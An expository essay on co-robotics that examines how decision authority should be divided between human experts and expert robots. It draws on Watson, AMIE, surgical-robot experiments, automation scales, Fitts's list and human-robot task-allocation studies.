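# Co-robotics: how human experts and expert robots should divide the authority to decide

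## What co-robots and expert robots are

Co-robotics is work that people and robots do together, in the same place or on the same task. Engineers use the word broadly, for anything from remote-controlled surgery to household cleaning. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* (2016), Jason Millar and Ian Kerr use it more narrowly, for "any situation in which human and robot experts are working alongside one another". This raises a problem that need not arise under the broader definition. Two experts can recommend different actions, and a team that has to act needs a way to decide which recommendation to follow.

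### From cobots to co-robotics

The older word, "cobot", came from a project on truck assembly. In 1995 Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, mechanical engineers at Northwestern University, took up a research grant from the General Motors Foundation. At a plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, they watched workers guide dashboards and heating units into the cabs of pickup trucks on a moving line, work that tired people quickly and hurt their backs. The plant's robots ran behind fences. The engineers set out to build one that could safely share a load with a person, which they first called a "programmable constraint machine". According to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016), they offered $50 for a friendlier name, and a postdoctoral fellow, Brent Gillespie, won it with "cobot".

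*Cobots* (Akella, Peshkin and Colgate, 1997) describes an early cobot that rolled on three wheels. A computer steered the wheels, but no motor drove them. In open space, the computer turned the wheels to follow the worker's push, so the device moved like a caster. When the worker pushed it against a programmed boundary, the computer kept the wheels parallel to the boundary, so the load slid along it as if along a wall. The worker supplied the force and chose the direction, but the machine ruled out some directions, which gave it a very limited veto.

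The US government adopted a longer form of the word, "co-robots", in the National Science Foundation's *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)* (2011), which offered $40 million to $50 million a year for research on machines that work beside people or cooperatively with them. The foundation contrasted these with industrial robots, which factories isolate because they are large, fast and dangerous. It also asked for a "symbiotic relationship" in which human and machine each contribute their strengths to both planning and performing a task. But the call did not require the machines to have a specialist's competence. Gerkey and Majidi (2015), in *Co-Robotics*, count inventory handling and household cleaning as co-robotic tasks, along with surgery.

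Millar and Kerr wrote their paper for the first We Robot conference, held in Miami in 2012, according to Kerr's page on the paper. It was published in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. Their usage is narrower than the engineers' because both partners must be experts, but it is also wider because it includes machines without arms or wheels. Their main example is IBM's question-answering computer Watson, which shares a decision with people.

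### When a machine counts as an expert

Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert when there is strong evidence that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks with better results, on average, than the average human expert. The tasks must be of a kind that people associate with human expertise.

"Strong evidence" makes expertise a status that somebody has to establish. Millar and Kerr compare it to a doctorate, which professors confer once a student has shown that they can write papers, argue and pick out important problems. Even a superb machine is not an expert robot if nobody has tested it properly. "Well-defined" limits the status to specific tasks. Driving can qualify if specialists agree beforehand on how far the machine's safety record must surpass the average driver's, but being a good doctor in general is too vague to test. "Consistently" excludes a lucky run, although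 Millar and Kerr don't say how many trials are needed. The last clause does not require the machine to beat the best human or to win every time.

Millar and Kerr draw on the sociologist Harry Collins to explain why they call such a machine an expert rather than a very good tool. Collins studied how scientists reproduce one another's experiments and observed that the published method, even with the lab notes, was usually not enough. Scientists had to work beside someone who could already do the experiment to pick up tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules. Because the written rules leave this knowledge out, someone can have all of them and still fail.

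Programmers can read every line of Watson's code and still be unable to predict its answers, because the code operates on a vast, changing body of text and forms new associations as people mark its answers right or wrong. The code alone therefore does not fully explain Watson's success. Something else must explain the rest, and in human experts that is tacit knowledge. Millar and Kerr conclude by analogy that Watson has tacit knowledge too, "in a weak sense". They do not claim that Watson has desires or understanding, or that it is on a par with a human expert.

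This shows that Watson's source code doesn't explain its success, but it gives less support to the claim that whatever does explain it is knowledge. A program that shuffled cards according to live weather readings would also be unpredictable, and nobody would call it an expert. Watson differs because its answers tend to be right, which the definition already covers. A pocket calculator is predictable, but it beats any accountant at long division, so it arguably meets every clause of the definition. Yet Millar and Kerr say they would call a highly predictable program with constrained inputs merely a sophisticated tool. They seem to apply two tests, performance and unpredictability, but the definition includes only the first.

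Another objection is that human experts can explain their decisions. Millar and Kerr answer that explaining is one of several ways to demonstrate expertise, and that the main one is a rate of success. They add that Watson gave a rudimentary explanation by showing viewers its top three answers and its confidence in each.

Others reject the vocabulary altogether. Richards and Smart (2016), in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, a chapter of the same collection, warn against the Android Fallacy, the idea that robots are just like people. Lawyers reason about new technology through metaphors, and Richards and Smart fear that a bad one could have disastrous results. "Robots are, and for many years will remain, tools", they write (quoted on Slashdot). Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, argues that robots and AI agents lie on a continuum between tools and people, and that the law should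 assign rights and responsibilities accordingly.

Millar and Kerr never claim that robots are just like people, so the charge of fallacy mostly doesn't apply to them. The remaining disagreement is over which word misleads less. It matters mainly to courts, which have one set of rules for defective products and another for professionals who make mistakes. It matters much less to the question of who should decide, because Millar and Kerr's case for giving machines authority rests on the machines' success rate, and a patient has the same reason to care about the success rate of a very good tool as about that of an expert.

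### Three machines against the definition

In 2011 Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful human champions, and won decisively. Watson meets the definition of an expert robot because the task has fixed rules and a score, and its opponents were far better than the average expert. One televised contest is weak evidence of consistency, though Millar and Kerr accept it. They also mention two details that matter for later machines. Watson answered only when its confidence in an answer passed a preset threshold, so it succeeded partly by not answering when it was unsure. It also answered "Toronto" to a clue that asked for a US city, which shows that a machine can be better than the experts on average and still make mistakes that no expert would make.

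Millar and Kerr expected Watson's descendants to become the "go-to medical experts" if they performed as well as Watson had on television. The best known of them was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and which entered commercial use in 2015. It sorted treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies that compared this advice with the decisions of hospital teams of cancer specialists. In eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, the team's choice was either "recommended" or "for consideration" 81.52% of the time. Across all nine studies, with 2,463 patients, the team's choice was "recommended" only 52.74% of the time. Agreement also varied by country. For breast cancer, *Differential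 impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives 93% in one Indian comparison, 76% in a Thai one and 79% in a Chinese one, where economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement.

The studies measured how often Watson for Oncology agreed with the specialists, so no score, however high, could have shown it to be an expert robot. Perfect agreement would have shown it to be as good as the specialists, and any case in which it gave better advice than they did would have lowered its score.

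In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported a more serious problem than the agreement rates. Internal slides that an IBM health executive had presented the previous summer contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (Healthcare Dive). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed these errors to Watson's training, in which engineers and the cancer centre had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, along with the recommendations of a few specialists. IBM told Fortune (2018) that this was not an accurate or timely picture and that the product by then covered 13 cancers. Nobody reported harm to a patient. Watson's quiz win was not evidence that it could recommend cancer treatments well, which is why the definition ties expertise to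 a particular task.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a more recent Google system that questions patients about their symptoms and proposes diagnoses, has a much better record but still falls short. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched, ready to stop the conversation if necessary. No physician had to. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which list came from whom found no significant difference in quality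 between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The definition requires better results, and AMIE's were at most equal to the clinicians'. The study doesn't establish that they were equal, because a study of 100 patients can easily miss a real difference. The two sides also had different information. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript, including its possible diagnoses, before they saw each patient, and this may have influenced their own lists. AMIE had only the text conversation and could not examine anyone.

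### What the definition leaves open

A few months later AMIE looked like an expert robot after all. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports that in video consultations built on set clinical scenarios, its first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, against 77% for primary care physicians. The choice of cases plausibly explains some of the difference from the earlier result, but may not explain all of it, because this was a different version of the system. Brodeur and colleagues point out that real patients bring anxiety, unpredictable symptoms and very different ways of talking, and even their study left out pregnancy, mental health complaints and emergencies. Similarly, in a large British study, Google's breast screening system raised the detection rate when researchers used it as second reader on 115,973 past scans. But on current cases it at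 first exceeded the target rate for calling women back, as HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports. "Strong evidence" therefore has to come from cases like the ones the machine will handle.

The phrase "average human expert" is just as imprecise. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports that AMIE's first diagnosis was right 83% of the time in a test on eye disease, compared with 90% for residents, who are still in specialist training, 78% for the more advanced fellows and 83% for senior consultants. AMIE's standing therefore depends on which grade of doctor it is compared with, and because the margins of error overlap, even these differences may be due to chance. In practice, the relevant record is that of the doctor who would otherwise handle the case, who may be a tired resident or an outstanding consultant.

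It is also doubtful that average performance is the right thing to measure. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screenings from 2014 to 2018. At one setting the AI system's overall accuracy was comparable to that of the radiologists who had read each scan first. Yet of the cancers that screening had caught, the AI flagged 1,156 and the first readers 1,252. Of the interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, it flagged 117 and they flagged 39. The totals, 1,273 and 1,291, are nearly the same, but they consist of different women. (The radiologists' own readings helped to determine which cancers counted as caught at screening, which favours them in the first group and the AI in the second.)

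An average can also hide where the dangerous errors fall. In an invented example, a machine diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and the average doctor 85. Ten of the patients have a rare emergency, which the machine recognises in four and the doctor in eight. The machine meets the definition, but a patient with the emergency would be better off with the doctor.

In breast screening, there is time to resolve a disagreement. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* notes that in the British study, a third expert had to adjudicate more often between the AI and a human than between two humans. But the third expert was available, and the scan could wait. Now suppose, in another invented case, that a man arrives in an emergency room with crushing chest pain. An expert robot, with a better record on chest pain than the average emergency physician, recommends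 a clot-dissolving drug for a heart attack. The physician suspects a tear in the aorta, in which case the drug could kill him. Both have reasons, but there are only minutes to act, too few for the physician to work through the machine's reasons or call in a colleague. Which recommendation should the team follow, and who should have the right to decide?

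## What it means to have authority over a decision

Decision authority is the right to choose which action the team takes. In the emergency room, the physician has it if the staff will give or withhold the clot-dissolving drug as the physician decides, whatever the robot recommends. The physician has this authority even if the robot is right about the aorta and the physician is wrong.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

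Engineers who design cars that share the driving with a person distinguish authority from ability, control and responsibility, which usually accompany it. Ability is having the skill and the means, including enough time, to do a task. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility is a duty that someone takes on beforehand and may have to answer for afterwards, in law or otherwise.

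Ability, authority, control and responsibility can each occur without the others. A co-pilot may fly better than the captain on a given day, but the captain still has the authority to take over at any time. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel controls the car without having authority over it. A driver keeps that authority even after falling asleep and losing control. Suppose a factory tells a supervisor to stop a robot arm whenever it is about to hit something, but the arm completes each movement in a fifth of a second and the supervisor needs a full second to react. The supervisor has the authority and the responsibility to stop the arm but can't react in time.

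Under the engineers' rule, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The factory breaks this rule. It could comply by slowing the arm or by making whoever set the arm's speed responsible for collisions.

HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, broke the rule on purpose. Its cars had three modes, which differed in how much of the driving the car did. Normally the car could suggest a change of mode, but only the driver could make it. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the car could take over. Even then the driver could take back control, although he or she was assumed to be too slow to use it well. The designers accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that a driver always be able to override the car.

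The example also shows that there are two rights to assign, the right to steer and the right to change who is steering. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to examine when a machine should have the right to make that change. The change is risky whoever makes it, because nobody steers if the driver believes the car is steering while its software has left the steering to the driver. HAVEit's cars therefore gave up control only after detecting that the driver had taken it, for instance by force on the steering wheel.

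### Formal and real authority

A person can also hold the right to decide while somebody else makes the decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a paper about firms, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. The boss learns which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project that suits the boss best. Otherwise, the boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even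 though the boss always holds the formal right to decide.

Suppose the boss is a doctor and the subordinate is a machine that recommends treatments. In an invented example, the doctor has time to form an independent view in 10 of every 100 cases (*E* = 0.1), and the machine always has a recommendation (*e* = 1). The machine then effectively settles 90 cases, although the doctor signs all 100. Even a careful doctor would sensibly sign those 90 if the machine is usually right and there is no time to check. A hospital can therefore transfer real authority to a machine without changing any rule, by giving each doctor more patients.

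In the model of a firm, subordinates put in less effort when the boss is likely to overrule them, which gives the boss a reason to delegate. That reason doesn't apply to a machine, because its effort doesn't depend on how often the doctor overrules it. The doctor's effort still depends on the machine, since a boss gains less by investigating when the subordinate is better informed. As a result, doctors will tend to check a better machine less.

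Signatures alone can't show who has real authority. A doctor who studies 100 cases and agrees with the machine each time leaves the same record as one who signs without reading. They differ in what they would have done if the machine had recommended something else. A hospital could test this by including wrong recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many the doctor signs.

### Levels of automation

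Engineers have mostly described the division of authority with a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known one in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
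4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

A system can be at several levels at once, because making a decision involves several kinds of work. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In the chest-pain case, gathering and analysis might be highly automated, with a monitor recording the patient's heart rhythm without human help and software ranking the possible diagnoses. The robot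 then suggests one drug (level 4 for choosing), and a nurse injects it by hand (level 1 for carrying it out).

Parasuraman and his colleagues were more willing to heavily automate the first two functions than a risky choice. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the human's choice is independent. If the software shows the physician only the evidence for a heart attack, the physician still has full formal authority over the drug but may never consider a problem with the aorta.

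A more basic objection is that a single scale does not show who can stop whom. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the computer tells the human. Two robots that act first and report afterwards are both at level 7, even if only one has a stop button. No level describes a machine that can stop a person. The early cobot would rank near the bottom of the scale, even though no worker could push a load past its programmed boundaries.

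Defenders of the scale can fairly reply that it describes how much of the work each team member does and was never a complete account of authority. Designers can use it to compare systems quickly and record separately who can interrupt. Rating the four functions separately also makes the scale somewhat less crude. Even on this view, a team needs more than the level to know what to do when its members disagree.

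### Six forms of authority

To know who has authority over a decision, a team of two needs to know which rights each member holds over the other. Six kinds of right cover most arrangements. In the table, the "holder" is the member who has the right, whether human or machine.

| Form | What the holder may do | Who wins a disagreement | What happens if the holder is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommend an action | The partner | The partner decides alone |
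| Consent before action | Approve or refuse the partner's proposal | The holder, but only by preventing the action | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Block the partner's action | The holder, but only by preventing the action | The partner's action goes ahead |
| Override | Replace the partner's decision | The holder, if there is time | The partner's decision stands |
| Appeal to the other party | Make the partner reconsider before acting | The partner, after reconsidering | The partner's first decision stands |
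| Sole decision | Decide without consulting the partner | The holder | The team has no decision |

These forms correspond to part of the ten-level scale. At level 4 the machine can only advise, at level 5 it needs the human's consent to act, and at level 6 the human can veto its decision. The table also applies with the roles reversed, as when the cobot had a veto over the worker.

A person whose consent is required and a person with a veto can both prevent an action by refusing. The two powers differ only when the holder is silent, which may happen often in a busy hospital. Suppose the robot in the emergency room controls the pump that delivers the drug, and the physician has been called to another bed and can't judge the robot's diagnosis. The pump starts if the physician has only a veto, but the patient gets no drug if the robot needs consent. Which rule is safer depends on whether the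 robot is right about the heart attack.

Neither the right to block a decision nor the right to appeal it lets the holder choose an alternative. A physician who blocks a heart attack drug protects the patient from one danger, but if the patient is having a heart attack after all, he is now going without treatment. To order a scan of the aorta instead, the physician needs the right to override. If each member of the team can block the other, every disagreement ends in inaction, which is tolerable when the patient can wait and possibly fatal when he can't. Appeals also cause delay, so they need a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.

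Silence can also be hard to interpret. Watson's programmers knew that its silence on *Jeopardy!* meant low confidence. But when a machine with a veto raises no objection, it may have checked the action and found nothing wrong, or its sensor may have failed. A human supervisor's silence is just as ambiguous. A team can remove some of the doubt by requiring an explicit "no objection", though this adds a step.

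### Surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a separate scale for surgery in *Medical robotics* (2017), with levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it guides or constrains them while the surgeon stays in continuous control, much as the cobot did with its boundaries. At level 2, once the surgeon starts it, the robot performs a specific task by itself, such as sewing along a line the surgeon has marked. At level 3 it works out one or more plans, and the surgeon selects or approves one. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it performs a whole operation without a human.

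Hospital robots are still near the bottom of this scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0. A robot's appearance doesn't indicate its level. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a humanoid robot held the instruments during gallbladder removals on live pigs, but it had no authority over any decision because a senior surgeon directed it from a console.

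The best-known recent attempt at higher autonomy took place at Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that performed one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. The system ran on a da Vinci, a two-armed robot that surgeons ordinarily control by hand, and succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested.

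The system has two models trained on recordings of people doing the same work. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first processes recent camera images every three seconds and outputs an instruction in ordinary language, either the next of 17 steps or a correction. The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. To teach the system to recover from errors, the researchers also recorded demonstrations that began with deliberate ones, such as a missed grasp. A video published with *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier wrongly closing in on both tubes before the first model redirects it to one.

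Humans still loaded clips and changed tools while the robot paused, a job a surgical nurse usually does. They could also correct the robot by speaking to it, which counts as an override in the table. None of them used the override in the eight tests, and the robot carried on when they were silent.

The system is hard to place on Yang's scale. It judged when to move from one step to the next and when to correct an error, which is more than a level 2 robot does when it sews along a marked line. But it learned the sequence of steps from humans, and it didn't decide whether the gallbladder should come out. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", which is accurate as long as nobody takes it to mean authority over the operation.

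Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in ten. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. They may also have been unusually easy. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset, covers the same stage of the operation and also divides it into 17 tasks. It left out about 10% of pig gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. For the gallbladders it included, people dissected the tissue beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible. If Kim and colleagues prepared their organs in the same way, humans had already made some of the hardest judgements.

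In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. That doesn't make it an expert robot, because nobody has shown that its results are better than an average surgeon's.

Experiments in 2026 have begun to include the bleeding and breathing that earlier tests lacked. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) trains and tests a robot that sucks away blood and seals wounds with heat, using pig spleens outside the body with artificial blood pumped through their vessels. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a learned system remove the appendix from live rabbits. It completed the operation in three of four animals, and all four were alive a week later.

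The rabbit experiment divided authority too finely for any single level to describe. The surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control, then pressed a key to tell the system which of four phases the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The system chose the movements within each phase. It could also request the electric current that cuts tissue, but the current flowed only if the request passed five checks, one of which was a lock the operator controlled. The surgeon could take over at any moment.

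In the operation on the fourth rabbit, separate software that limits the joints of the robot's arms stopped the robot, not the surgeon or the learned system. This happened at the handover, before the learned system had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. The software could veto an action but could not choose an alternative, so a human who could operate had to be available.

The surgeon could override the system, but had little time to do so. The system was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal, and current flowed for 3 to 5 of those seconds. A surgeon who saw the wrong tissue between the jaws would have had to react within that time. This is a milder form of the factory supervisor's problem.

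Other designs assign the decision to neither party and instead use shared control, which blends the surgeon's commands with the robot's according to how certain the system is. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot as an example. According to *ArthroCut* (2026), this suturing robot has stitched soft tissue in live animals more consistently than human surgeons. Blending works well when the surgeon and robot differ slightly over how hard to pull a thread, but it is dangerous when they differ over which way to go. If the surgeon steers to the left of an artery and the robot to the right, the average path goes through it.

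Yee and colleagues left the phase to the surgeon before the first live operation because their model could not recognise it reliably from the camera images. With the camera used on the live animals, the model agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, the system completed the approach to the cut in 81% of attempts when it had the correct phase, but in 25% when it relied on a model trained on video of the demonstrations.

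## Dividing the work in advance, and who should do the dividing

Yee and colleagues left the phase to the surgeon in the rabbit operations. Engineers call this function allocation, which means assigning kinds of task to the human or the machine before the work begins. It prevents some disagreements, because team members make no recommendations about tasks they have no part in. But somebody has to decide who gets which task, and that decision is also a form of authority.

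### Fitts's list

The best-known method dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control. He and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, which are roughly these:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
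| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading of the Fitts list, designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a rough but sound theory of what people automate. They cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions that found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

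Some of the entries are out of date. Software can now find patterns in mammograms about as accurately as radiologists. Fitts and his co-authors warned that this sort of thing would happen, because they could not foresee what machines people would build. An engineer can update the entries and keep the method, but the method also needs measurements of how well people do each task. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation, note that nearly 35 years after the list appeared, a critic was still complaining that allocation methods presumed such data would exist. The method also can't be used to assign a task that human and machine do equally well, or that both do badly.

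Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. He argued that once engineers describe people in terms that make them comparable to machines, they can replace them with machines, so the method eventually leaves people no role. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly complains that the discipline tried from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them with. De Winter and Dodou answer Jordan that the human column includes abilities nobody could describe mechanically. This answer is weaker now because engineers no longer need such a description to automate a skill. The gallbladder robot at Johns Hopkins learned from recordings of people doing the work, so nobody had to put all of their skill into rules.

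### The work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject such lists altogether. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They object that automation changes the work people still do. People have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine, so a designer can't take one task out of a job and expect the rest to stay the same.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, 90 of them easy, and the hospital gives the easy ones to software. The radiologist still has more than a tenth of the work, because the remaining ten scans are the hardest, with no easy ones in between. The radiologist may also have to catch difficult scans that the software has classed as easy, which is a new task.

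Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The usual approach left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) adds that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful and adaptable. A list of tasks omits this adaptation, so a designer who relies on the list may leave people no time for it.

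Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and automation work well together. De Winter and Dodou reply that such theories don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function, and they are right that someone still has to decide. But Dekker and Woods's objection does change what evidence should inform that decision. The hospital in the example should compare how well the whole department reads scans before and after the change, rather than only comparing the software's score on the 90 easy scans with the radiologist's.

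Another reply is that the team can reassign tasks as conditions change, which is called dynamic allocation. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as determining who should lead or assist at any given moment. For example, a robot might take over a job when the worker's posture becomes unsafe and give it back once the worker has recovered.

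Dynamic allocation deals with part of Dekker and Woods's complaint, that lists treat the strengths of people and computers as fixed. It deals less well with the changes in the human's work, because keeping track of who is doing what is a new task. The designers of the HAVEit cars had the same problem when they had to make sure that either the driver or the car was always steering.

### A robot that works around the person

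Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, describe a recent dynamic method for light assembly. They tested it on tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces form a figure. The software never assigns anything to the human. The person picks up any piece that can go in next, and the software chooses only what the robot does. It works as follows:

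1. Before the work starts, engineers write a model of the task. It lists every activity, the objects involved, what must come first, whether the robot can do it, and what the correct result looks like.
2. During the work, a camera follows the person's hand and the pieces. From their movements the software infers which activities the person has finished, and whether correctly.
3. A language model turns spoken requests, such as "Start by placing the chest", into preferences about who does which activity.
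4. The software gives each activity several numbers and multiplies them to get a cost.
5. The robot performs the activity with the lowest cost above zero, and the software then chooses again.

The software rules out an activity if any of the numbers it multiplies is zero. It enters a zero if somebody has already done the activity, if the robot can't do it, if an earlier step is missing, or if doing it could interfere with what the person is handling. A request for the robot to do the activity multiplies the cost by 0.01, and a request by the person to do it themselves multiplies it by 100. The last number is higher for pieces closer to the person's hand, so the robot tends to take pieces that are harder for the person to reach.

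In an invented example, three pieces lie 20, 40 and 80 centimetres from the person's hand. The software divides 1 by each distance and scales the results so that the largest is 1, which gives penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The robot takes the farthest piece because it has the lowest penalty. If the person had asked the robot to place the nearest piece, the software would have multiplied that piece's penalty by 0.01, reducing it to 0.01, and the robot would have taken that piece first.

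The method therefore finds the lowest-cost next step for the robot, rather than planning the whole job or minimising the total time. The software updates the costs 100 times a second, but the robot finishes its current activity before it responds to a new request.

The arithmetic also limits the person's authority. When the person asks to do a piece, the robot incurs a large penalty for taking it but isn't forbidden to, so it will still take the piece if nothing else is available. To be sure of keeping a piece, the person has to pick it up.

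### When people preferred the robot to assign the work

An earlier experiment suggests that people sometimes don't want to choose their own tasks, contrary to what Merlo and colleagues assumed. For *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues recruited 24 people around a university campus to assemble a Lego model. Each participant's teammates were a PR2 robot and a human assistant played by an experimenter.

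The team had to fetch and build eight kits of parts. To fetch a kit, a worker went to one of two stations, checked the parts and carried them to the building area. The robot could only fetch, and each trip took it two minutes. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

Each participant worked under three conditions, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, the participant wrote down who would do each of the 16 subtasks. In another, the participant chose only their own subtasks and the robot divided the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot used scheduling software called Tercio, which looks for an even division of the work, finds an order that satisfies the constraints, and then tries other divisions in search of a better schedule. In all three conditions, the robot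 ordered the tasks and the software signaled everyone when to start, so participants did not control the whole schedule even when they allocated every task.

The table gives the average times in seconds. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which a human took the robot's place.

| Who allocated the tasks | Planning, with robot | Assembly, with robot | Planning, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
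| The participant | 315 | 582 | 220 |
| The participant (own tasks), then the robot or human co-leader | 108 | 564 | 106 |
| The robot or human co-leader | 30 | 520 | 30 |

With the robot, planning and assembly together took 897 seconds when the participant allocated all the work and 550 when the robot did. Planning accounts for 285 of the 347 seconds saved. The participants planned only once in each condition where they allocated any of the work, so practice might have narrowed the gap considerably.

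Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks, and least willing if they had to allocate them all themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that people would like partial control best and no control least. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache", but another wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

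The participants also gave themselves too much to do. Compared with the robot's allocation, they took on about 12% more work when they chose only their own tasks and 11% more when they allocated everything. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. But the participants had a list of how long each worker needed for each subtask, so not knowing the times can't be the whole explanation. Some may have liked the work, and one said some tasks were more fun than others.

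In the second experiment, the human co-leader worked at the robot's pace and pretended to draw up the schedule with pen and paper, though the same software actually produced it. People showed much less sign of preferring to hand over control. Their ratings differed between conditions on only two questions, about how satisfied they were with the team's performance and whether it had worked as fast as possible. They also did not overload themselves overall. When they chose only their own tasks, they took on about 11% less work than the software would have given them.

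Participants trusted and respected the human co-leader more than the robot. But on most of the questions, the robot's ratings depended more on how much authority it had than the human's did. Better scheduling by the robot can't explain this difference, because the same software made the schedules in both experiments. Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to be more impressed by a robot that could organise a team than by a person who could. If that is the reason, some of the preference for the robot may be due to novelty, which would wear off in a real job. Each participant spent only about 90 minutes on the experiment.

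### When people preferred to choose for themselves

Merlo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their 14 participants, students and staff at the Italian Institute of Technology, each assembled two tangrams (14 pieces in all) with a robot arm, once under each of two conditions. In one, participants chose their own pieces and told the robot what they wanted it to do, using the method described above. An experimenter recorded which pieces they had placed, because the camera software was too slow to track so many. In the other condition, a screen assigned pieces to both partners, and participants could place only the ones they were given.

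Twelve participants preferred to choose, one preferred to have pieces assigned and one had no preference. When participants chose, they finished sooner, spent less time waiting and reported less frustration. Their ratings of mental effort did not rise significantly.

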